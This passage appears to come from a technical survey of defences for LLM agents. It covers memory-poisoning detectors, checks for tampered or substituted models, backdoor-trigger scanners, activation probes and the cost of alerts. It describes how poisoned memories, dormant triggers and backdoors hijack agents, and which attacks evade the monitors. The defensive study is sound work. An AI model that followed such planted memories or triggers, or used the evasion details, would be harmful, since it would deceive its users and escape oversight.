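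| Benchmark | Agent's model | Base rate | Best prompted model, average precision | DriftGuard, average precision | DriftGuard, recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Gemma-4-12B | 0.052 | 0.315 | 0.450 | 61% |
| MINJA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.063 | 0.349 | 0.459 | 61% |
| MINJA | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.064 | 0.369 | 0.499 | 67% |
| AgentPoison | Gemma-4-12B | 0.084 | 0.413 | 0.531 | 66% |
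| AgentPoison | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.096 | 0.441 | 0.559 | 65% |
| AgentPoison | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.106 | 0.477 | 0.614 | 73% |
| MPBench | Gemma-4-12B | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.218 | 48% |
| MPBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.209 | 48% |
| MPBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0412 | 0.1297 | 0.2415 | 55% |

DriftGuard's lead is consistent, and on MPBench it scores nearly twice as high as the best prompted model. But most of its flags there would still be wrong. Take 10,000 retrieved memories in the last row. About 412 cause a deviation, and DriftGuard flags 55% of them, or 227. It also flags 10% of the other 9,588, or 959. Its precision is therefore

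$$\frac{227}{227 + 959} \approx 0.19$$

About one flag in five is correct. The same calculation for AgentPoison with GPT-5.6 Luna gives 46%, mostly because deviations are more common in that benchmark. Deviations are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If one memory in a thousand caused a deviation and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 180 would be correct.

The same memory can be harmless at one step and harmful at another. Removing the agent's history from the risk model's input lowered average precision with GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.614 to 0.475 on AgentPoison and from 0.242 to 0.142 on MPBench. Shuffling the history made the predictions even worse than removing it.

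The exact scores are a little uncertain. The complete system's average precision on MPBench is 0.2415 in the main comparison but 0.2212 in a later test that appears to use the same settings. That difference is much smaller than DriftGuard's lead over Claude Opus 5.

### Results in live defence

A false alarm does less harm with DriftGuard than with a system that blocks actions, because DriftGuard rewrites the memory and lets the task continue. The researchers tested this on three other benchmarks, with three attacks on each: explicit hijacking instructions, forged records of past work, and dormant memories that wait for a trigger.

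The evaluation of DriftGuard compared it with a language model that inspects each memory and with adapted versions of two published defences. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) limits the influence of any single record by running the agent on random selections of memories and following the majority. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning that each memory leads to and discards outliers.

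The first two columns are simple averages over the nine combinations of benchmark and attack. The researchers measured delay and tokens on 100 tasks.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed | Added delay per task | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 43.9% | 0 s | 0 |
| SMSR, adapted | 27.2% | 47.5% | 17.2 s | 1,842 |
| Language model as auditor | 12.8% | 52.8% | 8.5 s | 3,127 |
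| A-MemGuard, adapted | 9.7% | 55.7% | 6.2 s | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 5.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 s | 986 |

DriftGuard had the lowest attack success rate and the highest task completion in all nine combinations, though some margins were tiny. Against forged records on STATE-Bench, a benchmark of long workflows, agents completed 53.1% of tasks with DriftGuard and 53.0% with A-MemGuard. The largest improvement came against dormant memories on Mem2ActBench, a test of memory-dependent tool use, where the attack success rate fell from 77.4% to 3.3%. Rewriting causes about 80% of DriftGuard's delay, and scoring causes the rest.

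The thresholds behind these results are very low, at 0.033, 0.081 and 0.093. On Mem2ActBench, DriftGuard rewrites a memory if the model estimates even a 3.3% chance of one of the four effects. Such a threshold probably triggers many unnecessary rewrites, but the paper doesn't report how many. Task completion collapsed when the researchers lowered the threshold until DriftGuard rewrote almost everything. All the live tests used poisoned memories, so they don't measure how DriftGuard affects an agent that nobody is attacking.

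The comparison may also understate SMSR. Sharma's original design has two parts. The first signs each record when the agent saves it through the normal route, and later ignores unsigned records. The second deals with attackers who can use that route. It retrieves 20 records, picks five at random, runs the agent on those five, and repeats this until it has five answers. One hostile record among the 20 has a 25% chance of appearing in any run. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five runs is

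$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} (0.25)^i (0.75)^{5-i} \approx 0.104$$

The attacker should therefore control the majority at most 10.4% of the time, and Sharma measured 8.0% in 450 trials. The version in the DriftGuard tests removes memories that change the agent's action and doesn't include signing. Sharma also found SMSR and A-MemGuard about equally effective against a single hostile record, which is hard to reconcile with the large gap in the table.

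### How far does the causal claim hold?

In live use, DriftGuard predicts the result of a rerun instead of performing one, so a flag is evidence but not proof that a memory would change the outcome. An investigator could get stronger evidence by rerunning the task later for the few flagged memories, if the system saved its earlier state.

The paper proves that its reruns measure a memory's average effect if only the chosen memory changes, the runs don't affect each other, and both start from a faithful copy of the same situation. A benchmark with simulated tools can meet these conditions. Dana's mail server can't return to its state before the assistant sent a message, so her company would need a simulated mailbox to produce training data.

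Language models also vary between runs, and a shared random seed doesn't fully prevent this once the prompts differ. Taking a majority vote over repeated pairs reduces this noise. If an irrelevant memory seems to matter in 20% of pairs by chance, it will seem to matter in most of a set of three only about 10% of the time. Going from one repetition to three raised average precision on AgentPoison from 0.582 to 0.614, and further repetitions didn't help.

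Voting also hides occasional harm. If neutralising a memory prevents a theft in 30% of pairs, the "attack removed" label will be "no" about 78% of the time, even though a 30% chance of theft is far too high to ignore in a payment agent.

#### The rewrite depends on another model's judgement

GPT-5.6 Sol neutralises the memory, so the test measures the effect of whatever the model removes. It is instructed to remove malicious directives and trigger-based rules but keep ordinary facts. It receives only the memory, not the user's task.

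This could be a serious problem for the invoice note from the supplier's brochure, because nothing in its wording shows that the address is false. GPT-5.6 Sol might leave the address unchanged when rewriting the note. The researchers exclude pairs in which the rewrite fails to remove the suspected harm, so the risk model may see few such examples during training. Even if DriftGuard flagged the note in live use, the same model might return it with the false address intact.

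#### Several memories can share the blame

DriftGuard changes one memory at a time, which the paper acknowledges doesn't capture interactions between memories. If three retrieved notes all contain the attacker's invoice address, neutralising one leaves two others that produce the same payment, so the test clears each note. Finding the group would require changing several notes together, and the number of possible non-empty groups rises from 15 for four memories to 1,023 for ten.

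Changing one memory at a time should work better when an attack needs every piece of a claim, because removing any piece stops the attack. But each piece may look like an ordinary fact, giving the rewriting model no obvious reason to change it. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), a claim split across several records succeeded in all 15 trials against an undefended agent, in a task that involved blind-copying mail.

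DriftGuard can sometimes catch repeated records anyway. In one example from Mem2ActBench, three of the four retrieved memories contained the same hostile rule, which replaced a transaction code with a false one. DriftGuard gave them scores of 0.412, 0.325 and 0.203, all well above the threshold, and the agent then used the correct code. The risk model may have learned to recognise such rules from cases where a single record caused the harm. However, the researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often DriftGuard catches groups of repeated records.

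Two other approaches don't need to identify the one memory that changed the agent's action. ZoneClaw keeps outside claims in a low-trust part of memory and lets them guide the agent only if they agree with a source that the attacker can't write to. It stopped all 30 attacks by attackers who knew its design. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for coordinated records by checking their metadata as well as their content.

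#### New attacks are a separate test

The researchers trained DriftGuard's risk model on examples from the same benchmarks they used to test it, and they chose a separate threshold for each benchmark. They didn't split any run between the training and test data, but both sets presumably contain the same kinds of attack. The paper lists unseen attacks and unfamiliar tasks as open problems. A company should therefore expect weaker results than 5.2% until it has tested DriftGuard on its own agents with attacks the risk model hasn't encountered.

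### Comparing memories or investigating afterwards

A-MemGuard also works before the agent acts, while MemAudit starts after someone has noticed harm.

| Method | When it works | How it identifies a memory | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriftGuard | Before each action | Predicts what would change if a model neutralised the memory | Training data from reruns |
| A-MemGuard | Before each action | Compares the reasoning that each memory leads to | Several relevant memories, most of them honest |
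| MemAudit | After observed harm | Deletes the memory, reruns the task and looks for contradictions | A known failure that the investigator can reproduce |

#### A-MemGuard

Suppose an agent has a memory that reads "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which seems reasonable until a phishing message arrives. A-MemGuard combines the current request with each retrieved memory separately and has the model explain what it would do in each case. It reduces each explanation to a short chain of steps, then measures how much each chain differs from the others. If one memory leads the agent to favour the phishing message and the rest don't, A-MemGuard drops that memory.

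It also saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with past lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one. This is meant to stop an agent from saving a bad decision and later treating it as a successful precedent.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by more than 95%, but only their best results reach that figure. In tests of AgentPoison against a health-records agent, A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate at the retrieval stage from 100% to about 2% or less. The success rate for the complete attack fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retrieval method. MINJA's success rate in a general question-answering test fell from about 66% to about 25%. Accuracy on harmless health-record tasks changed by −11.7 to +1.3 percentage points.

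The number of memories matters because the method relies on a majority. In one health-records test, the complete attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. With only one memory, there is nothing to compare, so an adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check but doesn't treat the memory as safe. This could affect Dana's assistant, which may have only one note about where to send invoices.

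In DriftGuard's test with explicit hijacking instructions, A-MemGuard reduced attack success on Mem2ActBench from 46.7% to 10.1%, even though three of the four memories were hostile. A hostile majority should defeat A-MemGuard's comparison, so the saved lessons or the model's own caution may have helped, but the paper doesn't separate these effects.

#### MemAudit

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses what happens after an agent has done something harmful. An investigator collects the failed runs and gives each stored memory two scores.

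The first comes from reruns. Let $h$ be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For a harmful output $y$ and the output $y^{(-i)}$ that the agent produces without memory $i$, the score is

$$C_i = h(y) - h(y^{(-i)})$$

For each failed run, MemAudit scores a memory 1 if deleting it prevents the harm and 0 if the harm remains, then adds up the scores over all the failed runs. In some tests, the agent also repeated its search after the deletion, so another record could take the deleted memory's place. The score then measures the effect of replacing the memory, not just removing it.

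The second score, $A_i$, measures how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

$$D_i = 0.6\,C_i + 0.4\,A_i$$

It then removes the highest-ranked memories. All the scoring happens before any removal, so an early deletion can't affect the later results.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on MINJA attacks in question answering and online shopping, with three models. Attacks succeeded 50–83% of the time before MemAudit deleted suspect memories. Afterwards, the rate was zero in five of the six combinations of task and model and 10% in the other. Deleting the same number of random memories barely helped, and using only one of MemAudit's two scores left attack success at 28–50%.

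These results depend heavily on the weight of 0.6. With weights of 0.4 or 0.8, attacks still succeeded 19–40% of the time. The reported weight is the one that worked best on these same tasks, so it may work less well elsewhere.

MemAudit also fails abruptly as poisoned memories become more common. In the question-answering test, it stopped the attack completely when poisoned memories made up 20% of the store, but at 25% attacks still succeeded 40–70% of the time. At that point, the poisoned memories are consistent with one another and can replace any that the investigator removes. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the memory in such cases.

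A monitor can't test a memory without a record that the agent retrieved it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) lists MINJA-style attacks among those that rely on the framework to insert memories automatically. A log of tool calls doesn't show these insertions. MemAudit can try to repeat the search later, but the memory store may have changed by then.

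## Can a monitor tell that the model itself has been altered?

The checks so far assume that Dana's assistant runs on the model her company chose, and that this model is sound. If either assumption is false, the assistant could send an invoice to the wrong address even with clean tools and a clean memory. Three faults would look the same from outside:

- **Altered or replaced weights.** Someone changed the model's files after their release, or the provider answers with a different model from the one it advertises.
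- **A planted trigger.** Training taught the model to misbehave when a certain phrase or situation appears, and the publisher released it in that state. This hidden rule is called a *backdoor*.
- **A misled model.** The weights are sound, but a tool description, document or memory led the model to use the wrong address.

For each pair, one observation usually tells the two causes apart.

| Possible causes | What to check | How to read the result |
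|---|---|---|
| Altered weights or planted trigger | Hash of the files in use, compared with the publisher's release | A mismatch points to alteration, a match to a trigger |
| Altered weights or misled model | Several reruns of the saved prompt on a verified copy of the model | The error disappears if the weights were altered, and persists if the input is to blame |
| Planted trigger or misled model | A search of the saved prompt for the wrong address | If the address is there, the input probably supplied it; if not, it came from the model |

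The causes can overlap. Someone could download a model, train a trigger into it and upload the result, or plant a trigger that makes a model more likely to follow instructions in hostile documents. A monitor can search the prompt with only a full trace, but it needs the weights to hash them or rerun the model, and a customer of a closed model doesn't have them.

### Checking the files

A model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampered code as ordinary malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are built to find such code, but they can't detect poisoned weights because the weights contain no malicious code.

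A company that runs an open model can hash every file when it approves the model and compare the hashes each time the model loads, as a host can do with tool definitions. A signature also identifies the publisher. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free tool that signs and verifies models of any format and size. To verify a model, the user supplies its files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models that users can verify this way.

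The hashes have to cover more than the main weights. They also have to cover any *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded on top of it, and the *chat template*, which turns the list of messages into the single text that the model reads. In GGUF, a file format for models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights and loads automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) points out that anyone with an ordinary file editor can change it. A hash of the whole file would reveal an edit that a hash of the weights alone would miss. A recorder that saves messages before the template processes them would also miss any text the template adds.

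A valid signature doesn't show that a model was trained without tampering. Google (2025) calls weights "uninspectable" and says that signing lets users verify a model's integrity and provenance. If an attacker slips poisoned documents into the training data, an honest publisher will sign the poisoned model, and every later signature check will succeed. The attacker may not need many documents. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models get larger.

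### Testing a hosted model

A customer who rents a model can't hash its files, so proving the model's identity cryptographically requires the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the customer can send the same prompts at intervals and compare the replies, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that this gives only a probability that the model is the same.

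Replies vary even when nobody has changed the model. Models usually pick each token partly at random. The underlying probabilities also fluctuate, because a provider processes many customers' requests together and spreads them over different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the possible first tokens moved around an average. Their test compares the averages from two periods:

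$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens compared, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods.

#### A worked example

Suppose a customer measures one token four times a day:

| Day | Log probabilities | Average | Difference from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.10, −1.12, −1.12, −1.14 | −1.12 | |
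| Tuesday | −1.11, −1.12, −1.14, −1.15 | −1.13 | 0.01 |
| Wednesday | −1.20, −1.22, −1.22, −1.24 | −1.22 | 0.10 |

To judge Tuesday's difference, the customer pools the eight values from Monday and Tuesday and considers all 70 ways to split them into two groups of four. The averages differ by at least 0.01 in 40 of the 70 splits, so a gap this large would appear by chance 57% of the time. For Wednesday, only 2 of the 70 splits (2.9%) give a gap of at least 0.10. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor flags Wednesday but not Tuesday.

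The test detects a difference but can't identify its cause. The provider may simply have installed faster software. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists new weights, a new inference engine, compression of the model and a changed system prompt among the possible causes.

Random variation adds more false alarms. At a 5% significance threshold, hourly tests of an unchanged model would raise up to about 440 false alarms a year. A 0.1% threshold would reduce that to about nine, but it needs more measurements, because four measurements a day can never give a p-value below 2.9%.

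#### What these tests detect

Chauvin and colleagues' test had an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 modified versions of five small models, using ten measurements on each side of the comparison. It detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Changes made through LoRA, a common way to train an adapter, were hard to detect with every method they compared. This is a concern because an attacker can use LoRA to plant a trigger.

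They also followed 189 real endpoints for more than four months. At six of the providers, they found 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. A company using ten such endpoints should therefore expect roughly 8 to 22 alerts a year from real changes, most of them presumably legitimate.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a test that needs only the reply. At the lowest *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness, a model almost always picks its most likely token. But for some prompts two tokens are nearly tied, and the answer varies between them. The customer finds these prompts by sending random ones three times each, then sends them again later to check for changes. Even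 a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If two answers used to be equally common, an unchanged model would give the same one ten times in a row with probability $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or 0.2%.

The researchers applied this to 131 endpoints and needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find the prompts on most production services. Changes that are not malicious also deserve attention. The researchers describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

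#### Testing for a substitute

Change detection doesn't help if the provider has served the wrong model from the start. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether replies come from the advertised model, even if the provider uses a substitute for only some of them. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising it finds each reply:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

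For each token, $s_t$ is the surprise, $H_t$ is its expected value under the model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. A reply from the advertised model should score near zero. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the whole batch closest to zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

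The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests, its detection rate for a provider that replaced 10% of replies was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised Qwen model and replies used ordinary user settings, the detection rate was 69% with one provider's copy and 0% with the developer's own. The 26 endpoints exclude services that compress weights heavily, add their own system prompt or ignore the requested temperature, so a customer of one of those would need to recalibrate the test. The outcome also depends heavily on which configurations are treated as legitimate. The model developer's own endpoint passed only because those configurations included the repetition penalties that real providers use.

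Benchmark scores are a poor way to tell whether a model has been altered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that *quantized* models, which store their weights less precisely to save money, score almost the same as the originals. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may treat recognisable test queries differently from ordinary requests. Keeping some test prompts private makes it harder for the provider to do this.

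### Scanning for a planted trigger

If the files match the publisher's release, the remaining question is whether the publisher released a model with a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that searches for the trigger in four steps:

1. **Make the model leak its training data.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and collects what it writes under 510 sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor.
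2. **Find repeated strings.** Text that recurs across the leaked examples may contain the trigger.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each string before a few ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction.
4. **Test the ten best.** It flags the model if a candidate changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signals, and a lower value is more suspicious:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

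$L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the rest of the prompt attends little to the candidate, which suggests a backdoor because backdoored models tend to process the trigger separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the output becomes unusually predictable. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its normal answer. The other three symbols are weights.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models found |
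|---|---|---|
| Repeats one hostile sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models from a public repository, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed hostile sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behavior.

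These results cover very few kinds of backdoor. The 41 models all have the same kind, with the same trigger and response. The last step also needs a measure of harm, and the researchers built separate ones for repeated text and insecure code. A trigger that changed only the recipient of Dana's mail would probably need a third. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

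A trigger can also be a subject or situation rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor. The experiment used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner, so it isn't a full test of it, but it suggests that step 1 could fail when no particular string recurs in the poisoned examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, for example "the year is 2028", when they already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

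Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that reads a model's weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models much smaller than those most agents use. It was less reliable on models trained to evade it. Across a wider range of attacks, the benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Searches often turned up ordinary jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training without a hidden trigger. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

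### Reading the model's activations

While the agent works, a monitor inside the model can look for signs that the model has been misled. As a model reads, each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. If the brochure gives Dana's assistant a new task, those numbers may change in a recognisable way before the assistant acts.

An early version of this idea, *Get my drift?* (2024), recorded the model's activations after the model had read only the user's task, and again after it had also read the outside text. A classifier then examined the difference. In Dana's case, a brochure with a hidden order to send mail should change the activations differently from an ordinary brochure.

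More recently, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that make many tool calls, using eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3. Just before the agent's next reply, a *linear probe* calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations and converts it into a probability that the latest tool result contained an injected instruction. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, agent instructions and applications that weren't in their training data. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data.

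The probe estimates whether the model has *read* an injection, but not whether it will obey it. Models often followed the attacker even when the probe detected a strong signal. The researchers used this gap in a defence that adds a short warning to the model's reasoning when the probe fires. The defence cut attack success from 34.6% to 0% on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. Another method, BASIS, comes closer to detecting that a model has taken up the attacker's task. According to *DriftNet* (2026), BASIS trains probes to separate inputs that the model would resist from those that would succeed.

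#### What the probe has learned

A high AUROC can be misleading. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that seven simple numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the text, are enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test without using the model. Injections in that test arrive at predictable points and make tool results longer. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem if that data has the same pattern.

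They then compared each attack with its *clean twin* (the same moment in the same task without the injection) and with other harmless text. They also trained a new probe on examples that included such cases. The table gives the median share flagged across six open models, in applications the probes had seen in training.

| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe | Probe with matched training data |
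|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | No | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% |
| Attack in plain text | Yes | 98% | 96% |

The standard probe follows Dong and colleagues' method. It still ranked attacks above their clean counterparts fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87, so it had learned something about injections, but at its default threshold it would be almost useless as an alarm. The better training data fixed most of this problem. With a stricter threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe also caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard probe.

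False alarms stayed low in unfamiliar applications, but the new probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold. A company should therefore include clean runs of its own tasks when it trains a probe.

Probes can also detect planted triggers as they take effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which probes predicted whether backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers built those models for the tests, and a backdoor trained to evade a known probe might not leave the same signal.

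#### Closed models

Like MindGuard's attention measurements, these probes need access to the model's internals. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results in many of its products, so a customer may benefit from a probe without being able to check or adjust it.

Dong and colleagues suggest a partial alternative. They gave Qwen3-8B the recorded text of other models' runs, and a probe on its activations detected injections about as well as each model's own probe. Dana's company could do this with its traces. The probe could detect an injection in the text, but it couldn't show whether the closed model had taken up the injected task, because the activations would be Qwen's.

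| Check | When it runs | Can a customer of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures of files | Before deployment and at every load | No |
| Log probabilities over time | During operation | Only if the service returns them |
| Nearly tied prompts | During operation | Yes, if the model has such prompts |
| *API-TAIL*'s substitution test | During operation, as an occasional audit | No, because it needs the advertised model's weights |
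| Trigger scan | Before deployment | No |
| Activation probe | During operation | Not on the closed model, but possibly on an open model that reads the trace |

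## What do alerts cost, and what should happen after one?

Attacks are presumably rare in ordinary use, so even a detector with a modest false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Dana's company uses servers that offer 10,000 tools between them, and ten of the tool descriptions are poisoned. With the 44% recall and 7.2% false-positive rate that Shaikh and Montaruli measured, a scanner would catch about four of the ten and wrongly flag 719 of the other 9,990. Its precision would be

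$$\frac{0.44 \times 10}{0.44 \times 10 + 0.072 \times 9{,}990} = \frac{4.4}{4.4 + 719.3} \approx 0.006$$

About one alert in 165 is correct. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, finding four of the ten poisoned tools takes 60 hours, and the other six stay connected.

### What a second check changes

Suppose a second detector examines only the flagged descriptions and keeps 90% of the poisoned ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 4 correct alerts and 36 false ones. Precision rises to 10%, and the analyst's work falls to a little over three hours. The second detector can't catch the six poisoned descriptions that the scanner missed, because it never receives them.

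This calculation assumes that the second detector still flags only 5% of harmless descriptions when the first has already flagged them. That may be far too optimistic. Most of the scanner's false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool, and a language model could flag them for the same reason. If the second detector also flagged half of the scanner's false alarms, 360 would remain and precision would be about 1%.

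Detectors can also miss the same attacks. With two detectors that each miss 56% of attacks, 31% of attacks would get past both if the misses were independent, and 56% would if both missed the same attacks.

*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, describes a three-stage design that uses pattern rules, then a trained neural detector, then a language model for uncertain cases. This order saves money, but a defender should also check whether the stages use different evidence. For a suspicious tool description, better second checks would be whether the text has changed since approval and whether any agent has made a call that its user's request doesn't explain, and Dana's time zone converter would fail both.

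### Alerts from whole sessions

Detectors that read complete traces have the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated how several detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were hijacked. The table converts the detectors' rates on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent traces, into counts for 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are hijacked.

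| Detector | Hijacked sessions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of calls | 14 | 44 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 217 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 307 | 5.4% |

AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The Claude version's precision was 32% on AgentDojo traces at the same attack rate. The monitor hadn't changed, so a company can't estimate its likely alert workload from someone else's benchmark.

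A fifth detector, which reads the full text of each trace, raised no false alerts on AgentDrift, but it had learned the wording of the program that generated the data. On AgentDojo it did no better than chance.

New tools can also cause many false alerts. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that the logistic regression had seen in training, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Dana's company might therefore see its alerts more than triple after replacing its tools, even without an attack. Retraining creates a similar risk, because the old threshold may be useless for the updated detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

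*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) recommends measuring a detector's false positives on the agent's own tool results, because results on ordinary prose don't predict them, and then calculating how many tasks they would block. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 2% of tool results and a typical task has four, blocking every flagged result would interrupt 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of harmless tasks.

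### Delay and running cost

Simple rules such as Agent Memory Guard, which takes microseconds, add almost no delay. Small trained classifiers are slower but still fast enough to run at every step. *GuardNet* (2026) describes one that runs on an ordinary processor, about 400 times faster than language models on the same hardware. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that uses a language model but limits its answer to one token, allow or block.

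Judges that write out their reasoning take longer. *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) check individual steps, while *Agent-Sentry* (2026) calls a judge only after checks that use less compute. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes designs for robots that call a model several times. These systems ran on different hardware and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

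| Check | Measured delay |
|---|---|
| Rules or a small classifier in *Agent-Sentry* | Under 10 ms per task |
| One-token model in *Persona Guardrail* | 19–25 ms median; about 60 ms at the 90th percentile |
| Small neural classifier in *GuardNet* | About 50 ms per input |
| Llama Guard 3, as measured in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 0.15 s per step |
| *StepGuard* | 0.60 s per call; 2.53 s per task |
| Language-model judge in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s per call |
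| *SAFETY SENTRY*'s own judge | 1.57 s per step |
| Designs with several model calls, for robots | 7.6–22.8 s per episode |

A slower judge may save money overall if it makes the analyst faster. Llama Guard returns only a verdict, so the analyst has to reread the whole record. *SAFETY SENTRY*'s judge adds 1.4 seconds but also returns a reason and, where needed, a question for the user.

Language-model judges also cost money for every token. *StepGuard* generates about 825 tokens per task, so 10,000 tasks a day would require more than 8 million output tokens, plus the text it reads. *Agent-Sentry* reduces this cost by sending only 3.1% of decisions to its judge. The average delay falls from 2.4 seconds to 0.073 seconds per task, although a user whose action reaches the judge still waits over a second. The saving depends on the earlier checks, because the judge can't catch an attack they have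 already allowed.

### When to block, ask or record

An alert that is usually wrong can still justify holding an action. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is correct, $H$ the loss if an attack goes through, and $c$ the cost of interrupting a harmless action. If holding the action would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when
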